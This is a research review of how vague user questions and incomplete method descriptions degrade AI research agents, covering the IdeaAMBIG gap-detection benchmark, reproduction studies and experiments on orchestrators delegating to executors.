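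Removing details from questions affected citations much less than coverage. Wen and colleagues measured citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany, for DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks. Removing all details changed precision from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and no omission changed it significantly for either agent. Wen and colleagues conclude that vague questions don't lead to more hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported claims. However, the measure covers only claims with citations, and about half of DR Tulu's cited documents failed to support their claims even when the question was complete.

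Two related benchmarks also report large losses. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed details such as time, place and criteria from 518 questions based on real searches on the Chinese search engine Baidu. With the shortened questions, their agent recovered 19.4 of 100 points from a reference answer it had produced with the full question. This probably exaggerates the loss, because a second run with the full question wouldn't recover all 100 points either. The score also depends on the judge, and was 27.7 with a GPT model and 32.2 with a Claude model. In *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the best search agent answered 13.73% of ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 71.50% with full context. However, the researchers had rewritten any question that models could answer without the missing details.

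### Why a reader may not notice

A reader can follow a citation to find out whether the source supports the claim, but this won't show that the claim is about the wrong group of patients. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a framework for evaluating citations, similarly scores how faithfully an answer reflects its source separately from whether the source's purpose fits what the user wanted. An answer to a factual question that accurately quotes a promotional page would score well on faithfulness and badly on fit. An accurate summary of studies from the wrong decade has a similar defect, which a reader who checks only the quotations will miss.

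Many readers don't check citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted each answer. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the citations at random from other people's questions, although they trusted answers with relevant citations more than those with random ones. Participants looked at a citation's web address for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), where users vote for the better of two answers, irrelevant citations were associated with users' preferences almost as strongly as supporting ones were (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). This is only a correlation, and the analysis of irrelevant citations covers about 800 conversations.

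A larger experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), found weaker effects. In it, 5,151 American adults saw a chatbot's answer, sometimes with labels for its sources. The labels made only a small difference to trust. Participants were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated correct answers 3.78 on average on a five-point accuracy scale and incorrect ones 3.63, and the incorrect answers included a dangerously high dose of a blood-pressure drug. One interviewee thought a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

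All these studies concern false or badly supported answers, so applying their findings to accurate answers to the wrong question is an extrapolation. People sometimes notice when a report answers the wrong question. The pairs in UNDERSPEC-DR exist because three researchers did, although Wen and colleagues had asked them to check every answer carefully. Someone with a tonsillectomy patient would surely notice if the report was about coughing up blood. It is harder to notice that a report mixes studies of adults and children, or that it covers the wrong fungus if the person wrote "a fungus" because they didn't know the species.

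### How the searches changed

Wen and colleagues also recorded every search the agents made. Several of their measures come from *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 14.44 million requests that agents had sent to an open search service. The table shows the results for questions with all their details removed.

| Measure | What it means | Change |
|---|---|---|
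| Refinement | The next search adds a condition to the previous one | Less frequent for all three agents |
| Change of direction | The next search turns to another aspect of the same topic | More frequent for all three |
| Drift | How far the last search is from the first in meaning | Rose for all three |
| Words from the question | Share of search words that appear in the user's question | Fell |
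| Untraced words | Share found in neither the question, earlier searches nor retrieved documents | Rose in most cases |
| New documents | Share of results that the agent had not retrieved in an earlier step | Rose for all three |
| Adopted words | Of the words new to a search, the share that appear in documents already retrieved | Fell for DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR |

A language model classified each pair of consecutive searches as a refinement, a change of direction, a broadening or a repetition, in which the search changed little. For example, an agent that searches for "tranexamic acid bleeding" and then "tranexamic acid bleeding after tonsillectomy" has refined its search. If it then searches for "tranexamic acid for nosebleeds", it has changed direction.

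To compute drift, another model turns each search into a list of numbers, or vector, so that searches with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Drift is

1 − cos(**v**₁, **v**ₘ),

where **v**₁ and **v**ₘ are the vectors of the first and last searches. It is 0 when they point the same way. Removing only the scope, or only the precise terms, raised drift significantly for DR Tulu but not for the other agents.

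Wen and colleagues think untraced words come mostly from the model's memory of its training. The agent fills the gap with its own associations with the topic, which may not match what the user wanted. Removing the scope raised the share of untraced words more consistently than replacing technical terms did, and removing preferences had no significant effect on where search words came from.

This account is plausible, but part of the change follows from how the measure works. It assigns each word to the first place it appears, starting with the user's question. If an agent searches for "tonsillectomy", the word counts as coming from the question when the question names the operation, but from somewhere else when the operation has been cut. An agent that guessed the user's meaning and ran the same searches would therefore appear to rely less on the user. The measure of adopted words has a similar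 weakness, because a word may appear in an earlier document without the agent having taken it from there. In Ning and colleagues' logs, about 54% of new search words could be traced to retrieved text in this way.

Some of the wandering may also be sensible, since an agent with a broad question should probably look at more parts of the topic than one with a narrow question. The finding about adopted words is more worrying, because the agents retrieved more new documents but didn't use them more to guide later searches. Still, Wen and colleagues offer the search behavior only as a possible explanation for the lower coverage. A direct test would check whether the runs that wandered most also lost the most points.

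### Noticing the gap

Agents seldom mentioned that something was missing from a question. Wen and colleagues classified each reply by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or answered without any sign of noticing a gap. GPT-5.4 mini classified most of the replies, after its labels closely matched human labels on 192 replies. The prompts didn't warn the agents that a question might be incomplete.

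Even when questions had lost all their details, agents showed no sign of noticing in 73% to 93% of runs on ResearchQA and ScholarQA-Bench. They showed signs of noticing more often on DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51% of such runs. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the benchmark, while DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR did so in at most 2%. When only one kind of information was missing, agents rarely asked the user questions. The main exception was GPT-5.4, which asked in 9.5% of runs on two of the benchmarks when precise terms were missing. Some of GPT-5.4's loss of coverage may come from these requests, since a reply that only asks a question covers nothing.

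In three of the four kinds of rewrite, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more coverage than runs in which it noticed nothing. This is not a reason for agents to leave their assumptions unstated, because an agent is more likely to notice a large gap than a small one, and a large gap does more damage whatever the agent does about it. Wen and colleagues suggest much the same explanation.

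Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 80 questions have a small gap that costs 10 points and 20 have a large gap that costs 40. Stating an assumption always helps, and reduces the loss by 5 points. The agent states one for 4 of the questions with a small gap and 10 of those with a large gap. The average loss is then

(4 × 5 + 10 × 35) / 14 ≈ 26 points with a stated assumption,

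(76 × 10 + 10 × 40) / 86 ≈ 13 points without one.

Runs with a stated assumption lose about twice as much as runs without one, although stating the assumption helped in every case. To measure the real effect of stating assumptions, an experimenter would have to use the same incomplete questions and randomly choose the runs in which to tell the agent to state its assumptions.

The coverage score also does not measure the benefit of stating assumptions. When a report opens with "I have assumed you mean adults", the reader can quickly see whether that assumption is wrong, which the citations would not reveal.

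### A study that found little effect of wording

In *From Simple to Impossible*, a study for the Technology Policy Institute, Lovin and Wallsten (2025) found that more specific instructions made no significant difference and that task complexity mattered far more. This seems to contradict the findings above. They asked agents to get data on fiber internet in Iowa from the US Federal Communications Commission's broadband map. The agents worked from screenshots and operated a web browser by clicking and typing, for up to 50 steps. Lovin and Wallsten tested six models with four prompts and ran each prompt 25 times per model. One model was retired before it could be tested on the last task.

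| Task | What the prompt asked for | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A | Go to the site, click "Download" and get the most recent data | 52% |
| B | Get the most recent data from the site | 46% |
| C | Get "all the fiber data" from the site | 0% |
| D | Work out how many locations gained fiber each year between December 2022 and December 2024 | 0% |

Tasks A and B are the only pair that differs in wording alone. The gap between them is 6 percentage points, or 8.6 points in the researchers' regression (p = 0.214). If the wording had no effect, about a fifth of such experiments would still show a gap at least that large. But the study is too small to rule out a useful effect, since a rough 95% interval around the 6-point gap runs from −3 to +15 points.

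The wording probably made no difference on tasks A and B because prompt B is hardly vague. It names the site, the state, the type of data and the release, so two competent people would download the same file. It leaves out only which button to press. Tasks A and B therefore test whether agents need navigation tips, while UNDERSPEC-DR removes information about what the user wants. Difficulty doesn't explain the missing effect on these two tasks, because agents succeeded about half the time and had plenty of room to improve.

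Neither prompt helped agents tell when they were finished, which caused more problems than the missing button did. Claude 3.7 downloaded the file repeatedly in 96% of its runs on task A and 80% on task B. Lovin and Wallsten counted these runs as only partly successful.

Difficulty better explains the failures in task D, at least for the calculation. The agents opened a file or two in a spreadsheet program, and none tried to write a script to process the data. But although the success rate was 0%, how far the agents got differed greatly between tasks. In task C, no agent retrieved the earlier releases, and most downloaded only the latest one. In task D, the prompt gave a start and an end date, and agents downloaded the data for all three years in 16% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, or about 55% on average. They were clearly able to get the older data. In task C, they failed to interpret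 "all the fiber data" as including past releases, a mistake a person could easily make. Lovin and Wallsten concede that the prompt could perhaps have been clearer.

The prompt for task D mentioned 2022 and 2024 but not 2023, the year that agents most often failed to download.

Task D also differs from Task C in requiring fewer releases and giving a reason for wanting them. With only four prompts, the regression can't separate the benefit of naming the dates from the harm of adding a calculation, because both changes were made together. Even so, the detailed results fit UNDERSPEC-DR better than the headline result does, since telling the agents which years to cover probably had a large effect, while telling them where to click had little measurable effect.

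The success rates are out of date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 as retired in February and June 2026, and Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest Claude model in the study, for retirement on November 30, 2026. Agents that use a computer through its screen have also improved. Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the tasks in a standard test of such agents in August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). A current agent might well manage the calculation in task D, but being better at using a browser would not help it work out what "all the fiber data" means.

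## Evidence from reproduction attempts on incomplete method descriptions

In the experiments above, a researcher or a model chose which details to remove, so the gaps may differ from those that authors leave by accident. Attempts to reproduce published research reveal accidental gaps. Someone tries to build a method from a paper, reaches a choice that the paper doesn't settle, and asks about it. If an author answers, the record contains the incomplete description, the point where the work stopped, and the missing detail.

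Records of reproduction attempts come from reproducibility reports by independent teams and from issue threads on GitHub, where researchers publish code and users report problems with it. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, collected 7,553 issues about 1,149 machine-learning papers. More than half concerned the setup, such as a configuration that didn't match the paper, rather than a crash or a wrong final number. *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of mismatches between papers and their code, includes 92 real cases drawn from reproducibility reports and GitHub issues.

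The records are better evidence of what gaps look like than of how common they are. Users may report only the first obstacle they meet or fix a problem without posting about it, and they can't report a wrong guess they never notice.

Older studies of people reproducing papers also suggest that the missing information matters. *Position* (2026), a paper on making machine-learning results easier to verify, reports earlier findings that readability best predicted whether others could reproduce a paper, and that success rose to 85% when the original authors helped. Authors who help may also write clearer papers, so their help may not explain the whole increase. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) defined readability as the number of readings an implementer needed to produce a mostly complete implementation, which isn't simply a matter of how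 much detail a paper gives. Successful reproduction was associated with detailed, code-like pseudocode, but also with having no pseudocode at all.

### How agents fill gaps in published methods

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 social-science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. A language model extracted each paper's methods without the results, and agents rebuilt the analysis from that description and the data. The best combination, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness, got the direction of the effect right for 91% of the estimates it produced, and over 80% were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value.

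A language model then compared the agents' code with the originals. It attributed the largest share of the differences to incomplete or incorrect descriptions of the code in the papers. These attributions are rough, since human reviewers confirmed only 33 of a sample of 49 and were unsure about another 10.

One paper didn't specify which number stood for Democrats in its data. Claude Code wrongly assumed 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. Counting errors therefore misses some gaps, especially for agents that guess well. Some of GPT-5.4's correct choices may not have been guesses, because in OpenCode it made more than twice as many tool calls as the other systems and read many more files.

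The same agent could also reach different results from the same description. When Kohler and colleagues reran two agents on 20 papers, 25% to 32% of the estimates compared between runs differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. Some of this variation may not come from gaps in the descriptions. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) reports that recovering an underspecified workflow from a paper's text is a major bottleneck, but a failed reproduction alone doesn't show whether the agent noticed what was missing.

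### How Ma and colleagues collected gaps

Ma and colleagues directly test whether models notice defects in method descriptions. Their benchmark, IdeaAMBIG, has 660 descriptions, each with one target defect and a recorded answer. In 163 of them, an implementer had run into the defect in practice, and the researchers constructed the other 497.

Of the real gaps, 121 come from GitHub. The researchers gathered 4,106 closed or answered issues from 50 repositories, picked out 800 threads that seemed to contain both a gap and an answer, and filtered these using language models and checks against the papers. The other 42 come from a pool of 396 reproducibility reports. The researchers found 233 candidate gaps in the usable reports and kept those that human reviewers judged genuine, self-contained and resolved by the evidence. They excluded problems with installation, hardware and access. They also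 had to exclude gaps that nobody had resolved, which may be the worst ones.

For each constructed item, the researchers took a complete description and removed, blurred or contradicted one important detail. They made 358 items from papers that others had reproduced and 139 from 43 research projects that experts had carried out.

Neither group is made up of the documents that implementers received. For each GitHub item, a language model wrote a description of 120 to 220 words from the paper's text and was told to avoid giveaway words such as "missing" and "unclear". Someone reading the whole paper might have found clues that the description lacks.

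Two people reviewed every item the researchers kept. In a separate check, two machine-learning researchers rated 50 real and 50 constructed items without knowing which were which. They judged the gap genuine in 92% of ratings for real items and 96% for constructed ones, and realistic in 93% and 91%, respectively.

The defects fall into three types with ten subtypes. The examples below come from the guide that Ma and colleagues wrote for annotators.

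| Type | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Definition; procedure | A paper doesn't make clear whether a test trains only a new final layer or adjusts the whole model |
| Incompleteness | Method procedure; model structure; data; way of choosing settings; evaluation | A model judges which answers win, but the paper gives neither the judge's version nor its prompt |
| Inconsistency | Objective; model design; formal definition | In the paper, three layers feed one after another into a classifier; in the code, the classifier receives the outputs of all three |

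Most real gaps are ambiguities, especially unclear procedures, whereas constructed gaps most often omit a procedure. Authors may be more likely to write an unclear sentence that seems clear to them than to forget a step. Users may also ask about unclear sentences more often than about missing steps.

### The parameter-matched baseline

The baseline example from the first section shows how small such a defect can be. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a gating network that sends each token to a few of them. In this example, a shared expert also processes every token. The paper compares this layer with an ordinary dense layer whose parameter count equals the mixture's "activated parameters". The dense layer therefore seems meant to match the active count rather than the total, but the paper doesn't define which parameters count as activated.

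Suppose, with invented sizes, that there are one shared expert and eight others, each with 10 million parameters, and that the gating network picks two of the eight for each token. An implementer could build a dense layer with

2 × 10 = 20 million parameters, counting only the selected experts, or

(1 + 2) × 10 = 30 million, counting the shared expert as well.

The recorded answer is to include the shared expert and the two selected ones. An agent that left out the shared expert would build a baseline a third too small.

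When told about this defect, DeepSeek-V3.2 asked exactly how "activated parameters" was defined and whether it included the shared expert, the gating network or only the selected experts. A direct answer would settle the size of the baseline. A question succeeds on the benchmark if it addresses the target defect, asks for enough information to resolve it, and doesn't assume an unsupported answer. The judge assumes that the person answering will supply only what is requested, so "Can you give more detail about the baseline?" would fail.

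### Three tasks, 13 models

In the first task, a model reads a description and decides whether it is codification-ready, meaning that two competent implementers wouldn't have to guess at the core method. In the second, it reads an incomplete description and identifies the most important gap. In the third, it is given the gap and either writes a question or names the file or document to inspect.

The table gives results on the real items. The first two columns use 100 incomplete and 100 ready descriptions, and the other columns use all 163 gaps.

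| Model | Accepts incomplete (%) | Rejects ready (%) | Names the gap (%) | Names and classifies it (macro %) | Successful question (macro %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 34 | 16.0 | 9.6 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 48 | 11.0 | 6.8 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 70 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | 68 | 9.2 | 5.9 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40 | 45 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 72.0 |
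| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 69 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 68.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 63 | 46 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 63.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 86 | 42 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 60.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 78 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 53.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 65 | 39 | 8.6 | 4.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61 | 72 | 8.6 | 5.3 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 | 79 | 8.6 | 3.2 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63 | 68 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 61.9 |

"Macro" means the researchers calculated a success rate for each defect subtype and then averaged those rates, so a rare subtype counts as much as a common one.

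GPT-5.6 Sol judged readiness correctly 67.5% of the time, but ten of the 13 models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Several of the ten were close enough to 50% for chance to explain the difference, but not Kimi-K3, which accepted 86% of the incomplete descriptions and only 58% of the ready ones. GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-32B also accepted incomplete descriptions more often than ready ones, by a wide margin. These four models were responding to something other than completeness, perhaps to the extra detail in a ready description, which may give a model more to question.

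Models also make different kinds of errors. Used as a reviewer, Kimi-K3 would let most incomplete briefs through, while Qwen3-8B would hold back nearly four out of five ready ones. Their overall accuracy is fairly similar, at 36% and 43%.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were the best at naming the gap, and the other models scored too close together to rank with much confidence. Qwen3-8B, a small model, named 14 of the 163 gaps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro named 11. Across the three tasks and both groups of items, the only statistically reliable difference between the two leaders was in judging the readiness of constructed descriptions.

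Differences between models are larger when they write a question about a known gap. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures mostly came from asking for too little. In one case, it asked which of two inputs should receive extra variables but didn't ask about a setting that had to change if the answer was the first input. Kimi-K3 asked for enough information almost as often as GPT-5.6 Sol (77.3% against 80.4%), but it built an unsupported assumption into 18% of its questions, compared with 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

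Constructed gaps were generally easier. On descriptions with constructed gaps, GPT-5.6 Sol judged readiness correctly 86.5% of the time, named 20.0% of the gaps, and scored 96.2% on questions. Benchmarks that use only constructed gaps may therefore overstate the models' ability.

### Why the models missed the gaps

To test whether finding the gap was the hard part, Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write questions for the same real items without telling it what the gap was. Its score fell from 80.6% to 13.6%. It made unsupported assumptions no more often than before, but it asked about things other than the gap.

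When GPT-5.6 Sol had to identify what a description left out, 66.3% of its answers concerned a different part of the method and 17.8% a neighboring decision. All its answers were specific enough to identify a problem. One description of a network that finds distinctive points in an image omitted the final layer, which produces 65 numbers for each cell of a grid. The model instead asked whether "8 × 8 cell grid" meant cells of 8 × 8 pixels or a grid of 64 cells over the whole image. A user might well find that question useful, but answering it would not supply the missing layer.

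The model named 34% of the real gaps in which an entire component was absent or undefined, compared with 9% of the smaller gaps, which made up 118 of the 163. A missing evaluation procedure is easier to notice than a missing operation inside an otherwise complete formula.

In one example of that kind, the formula for a graph-attention network left out a nonlinear step, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the description ready. That judgment is partly defensible, because the benchmark's guidelines let an implementer use the standard version of a named component, which here includes the missing step. However, an implementer who followed the written formula exactly would build a different network.

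Correct verdicts often came with poor explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol gave correct verdicts on 135 of 200 real descriptions, but only three of those verdicts had explanations that earned full marks.

### What the 9.6% score measures

Scores for the same ability vary widely with the strictness of the measure, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 9.6% doesn't mean that it found 9.6% of the real gaps.

| Measure on real gaps | Score (%) |
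|---|---|
| Right gap, type and subtype, averaged over subtypes | 9.6 |
| Right gap, type and subtype, as a share of all 163 items | 4.3 |
| Right gap, whatever the labels | 16.0 |
| Right gap on 50 items, with no labels requested and human judges | 40.0 |

The model got seven items entirely right and identified the gap in another 19 but misclassified it. The macro average is higher than the overall share of items it got right because the model did better on rarer subtypes. With ten subtypes, finding one item in a two-item subtype would add five points to the average. The 95% interval for the macro average runs from 3.1% to 18.7%.

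The 40% figure comes closest to what a user would care about, but it is probably somewhat high because the 50-item sample seems to have been easier than the rest. The original answers met the strict standard on five of these 50 items (10%), which would be five of the seven successes in the full set.

Some labels may be impossible to get right. When a GitHub thread revealed a conflict between a paper and its code, the item's description had to include only the paper's version. But the prompt for naming gaps allows an inconsistency label only if the description itself contains conflicting claims. A model that follows this rule can't earn full credit on such an item.

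A more general objection is that each item has only one target, although a description may have several real gaps. The judge's instructions require it to reject any other defect, even a valid one, so a model can find a real problem and score zero.

Ma and colleagues tested this by having two annotators read all 660 descriptions and list up to three possible gaps in each before seeing the target gap. The target was the most important gap in 91.4% of the real items and 95.6% of the constructed ones. In 4.9% of the real items, the annotators found another gap that would have blocked implementation on its own. The researchers then revised 21 items, split seven and dropped eight.

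Equally serious alternatives are therefore unlikely to explain most of the model's wrong answers. But the annotators also had a category for critical gaps of secondary importance, and the paper doesn't report how often they used it. No one checked how many of the model's rejected answers described real problems, either.

In another test, the researchers put two known defects into each of 50 constructed descriptions and let GPT-5.6 Sol report any number of defects. It named at least one of the two in 64% of cases, compared with 36% when each defect appeared in a separate description and the model could give only one answer for each. It named both in 8% of cases when they appeared together and 2% when they appeared separately, a difference that could be chance. The higher rate of finding at least one suggests that a short list is more useful than a single answer, but it doesn't show that the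 model's diagnosis improved, because the model reported 2.26 defects on average and each could match either target.

Li and colleagues had agents read a paper and its code, without running the code, and predict the problems that users had reported in a list of up to ten findings. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, matched 25.4% of the reported issues exactly, and 58.1% when related problems also counted. The researchers then examined 89 papers that each had one reported issue, which the agent's top finding didn't match. All 89 of these top findings had concrete evidence of a plausible problem.

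This result supports the objection to single targets, but it doesn't apply directly to IdeaAMBIG. Of the 89 findings, 23 concerned software dependencies or the computing environment, which IdeaAMBIG excludes, and only three were mismatches between the paper's procedure and the code. It is also easier for a finding to count as a plausible problem than as a gap that prevents faithful implementation.

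Human experts also found the IdeaAMBIG task difficult. On 50 real items, they scored 52.0% on the strict macro measure, 91.0% on readiness, and 90.0% on questions. Two researchers worked on each item and a third settled disagreements, so these are the scores of a small panel. They still show that many of the gaps can be found from the text.

### What supplying the answer changed

Ma and colleagues also measured how much resolving a gap in a method description improves the implementation plan written from it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote two plans for each of 50 real descriptions, once from the incomplete description alone and once when also given the defect, a suitable question and the recorded answer. This is an oracle study because the model received an answer it would normally have to obtain. Two people rated the plans without being told which version they were reading.

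When the model received the answer, the number of codification-ready plans rose from seven of 50 (14%) to 49 (98%). The test design partly explains the high figure, because the model was given the missing detail and the raters checked whether the plan was complete. Still, once the target gap was closed, other gaps rarely kept a plan from being ready.

Only 14% of the plans written without the answer recovered the missing detail, but raters found unsupported assumptions in just 6%. Most of the others must therefore have left the detail unspecified. An orchestrator could likewise turn a vague request into a longer, more polished brief that still omits details its executor needs.

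When a plan leaves out a detail, an executor writing code usually has to choose something. In a smaller test with 20 constructed items, GPT-5.6 Sol turned both kinds of plan into code.

| Result | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Passes all tests | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Implements the intended detail | 6 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Without the answer, at least three programs passed every test but didn't implement the intended detail. The evaluation covered single components, so it doesn't show how often such errors would change a paper's conclusions.

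### When a model reviews its own brief

A model that checks its own brief has to judge whether it is ready and find what is missing. The IdeaAMBIG scores suggest that a general request to check for completeness would be a weak safeguard. Suppose half of all briefs are ready and the reviewer makes errors at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates on real items. The chance that an approved brief is actually ready is

0.66 / (0.66 + 0.31) ≈ 68%.

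If only one brief in five is ready, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.66) / (0.2 × 0.66 + 0.8 × 0.31) ≈ 35%.

These calculations assume that research briefs resemble the benchmark's descriptions and that a model reviews its own writing as well as it reviews someone else's, though Ma and colleagues didn't test self-review. An orchestrator often has the missing detail in its context and could add it if it detected the gap, but that context may also make the gap harder to detect, as with "Fix the error".

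Asking the reviewer to list a few specific choices that an executor would have to guess is probably more useful than asking for a verdict. In Li and colleagues' tests, at least one of the best agent's first two findings was related to a reported issue for over 60% of papers, and at least one of its first four was for about 80%. Someone still has to decide which findings matter, and a related problem may not be the one that would cause the executor to make a mistake.

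## Experiments on what models write when they delegate

In the experiments so far, people or editing procedures produced the weak briefs. An orchestrator writes its own briefs, and it can weaken them by adding false information as well as by omitting details.

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared delegating with not delegating on questions that need only a web search. Four models were given short lists of facts to look up: release years of popular books, GDP figures, and facts about Nobel laureates and about products that won a design award. Half of each set is older, such as books from 2014 to 2019, and half is from 2025 or 2026, after the models' training data ends. Without web access, no model answered more than 6% of the newer book, GDP or Nobel questions correctly.

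The researchers compared three main setups. In the first, a single agent searches the web and opens pages itself. In the second, forced delegation, an orchestrator without web access must split the list and send each item to an executor that can search. In the third, optional delegation, the orchestrator may also answer an item from memory. The executor receives only its standing instructions and the orchestrator's brief, and the orchestrator receives only the executor's final reply. The orchestrator and executor are copies of the same model.

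### Accuracy with and without delegation

On the newer questions, the single agent averaged 0.75 accuracy, and the two delegation setups averaged 0.66 and 0.64. The table shows the results for two of the four sets.

| Model | Newer books: single agent | Optional | Forced | Newer GDP figures: single agent | Optional | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
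| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

GPT-5's score fell the most, from 0.89 to 0.43 and 0.35 on 2025 GDP figures. On the 2019 figures, it barely fell, from 1.00 to 0.97 and 0.98. Memory doesn't explain that difference, because GPT-5 got only 38% of the 2019 figures right without web access. It could evidently delegate a GDP lookup successfully, at least when the figure was easy to find.

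Some of the loss on newer questions may come from the search limits and from splitting the list among executors, neither of which depends on how the briefs were worded. On a list of four countries, the single agent had eight searches and twelve page visits to divide among the countries as it liked, while each executor had two searches and three page visits. The orchestrator could send out more executors, up to eight in all, but each started from scratch. A single agent could also answer the whole list from one page that covers many countries, while separate executors would each have to find that page.

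Delegation sometimes helped. Qwen did better when forced to delegate than when working alone in six of eight combinations of question set and period, gaining up to 25 percentage points on the newer products. Claude gained slightly on some older questions. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyze data, found a similar pattern across 35 pairs of models and benchmarks. Orchestration raised accuracy in 17 of the 18 pairs where the single agent scored 45% or less, by 14 points on average, and lowered it in 13 of the 17 pairs where the single agent scored above 45%. Chance probably exaggerates this pattern a little, since a single agent that scores low by chance leaves more room for an apparent gain.

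### When the orchestrator adds a wrong detail

A user asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 sent an executor to find the release year of Lord Huron's song "The Night We Met" instead. The executor reported 2015, which is correct for the song but not for the novel.

The brief was self-contained and had only one reasonable reading, so it would pass both of the usual tests of a good brief. The user's question would not, because it evidently gave the title without saying that it was a book's. Stojanovska and colleagues count the word "book" as a detail the orchestrator added. By adding it, the orchestrator hid the ambiguity of the user's request from the only agent that could have looked the title up.

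The orchestrator's instructions may have encouraged this by telling it to make each subproblem self-contained, which a bare title hardly is. An orchestrator can supply the missing detail from memory if it recognizes the title. Otherwise, it could still make the brief self-contained by writing that the user gave only a title and that the type of work is unknown.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers had a language model compare the user's question with the first brief about each book, or with the first search in the case of the single agent. GPT-5 added the most, and under forced delegation it specified the medium (book, film, song and so on) in up to 98% of its briefs about older books. The next table shows what percentage of the added media were right. A dash means there were none to score.

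| Model | Older books: single agent | Optional | Forced | Newer books: single agent | Optional | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99 | 70 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 91 | 76 | 93 | 63 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58 | 51 | 58 | 28 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen3-30B | 82 | 81 | 69 | – | 53 | 22 |

The authors' names that orchestrators added were also more accurate for older books. Between 60% and 100% of them were right, depending on the model and setup, compared with none for newer books. GPT-5 named an author much less often when the book was new, but it still added other details.

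The percentages don't show how many additions they are based on. There were only 100 newer books, so Claude's 0% figures could come from a handful of cases. Claude still got about 80% of the newer books right when it delegated. GPT-5 got 60% right under forced delegation, although only 6% of the media it added were correct, so wrong details can't always have led to wrong answers.

In one case, GPT-5's instructions described *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, as "the most notable film or short film" of that name. The novel appeared three times in the executor's search results, with the right year, but the executor was looking for a film and guessed 1913. The orchestrator passed that year on to the user.

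A single agent also makes wrong additions, though fewer, and it can correct them more easily because the user's question is still in its context with the search results. If it searches for a song and finds a new novel with the same title, it can see that the user never asked about a song. An executor sees only the orchestrator's instructions, so it cannot check them against the user's question.

Models also search for what they already believe when they aren't delegating. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of hard web searches, reports that on an older benchmark, more than half of agents' searches came from their own hypotheses rather than from leads they had found. This works well as long as the hypotheses are right, and on older benchmarks they often are, since agents answered up to 44.5% of that benchmark's questions without tools.

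Banning orchestrators from adding details would therefore also do harm. One orchestrator added that *Sebring*, a 2016 book, was by Kristen Ashley, which helped the executor find the right book. An orchestrator needs to have good grounds for the details it adds, or else label them as guesses.

### Irrelevant, missing and softened information

A brief can also include too much information, even if all of it is true. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can divide information correctly among several executors. A model receives a list of roles, such as dispatcher, coder and reviewer, and seven to 13 pieces of information in random order. It has to give each role exactly the information that role needs, either by listing the pieces or by writing the prompts. One piece is a distractor, such as advice on naming the tags in a prompt, which is useful to somebody writing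 prompts but to none of the roles.

An answer passes only if it gives every role all the information it needs and nothing extra. Averaged over 33 models, 17.2% of answers passed, and each answer contained about 2.2 misplaced pieces of information. Models left out information that a role needed and included information that it didn't, often in the same set of prompts.

The pass rate is a harsh measure because one superfluous sentence in one prompt fails the whole answer. The benchmark also doesn't run the executors, so it can't measure how much superfluous sentences hurt their work. Much of the superfluous text is probably harmless, but a coder who reads the reviewer's checklist may write code just to satisfy it, which makes the review less useful.

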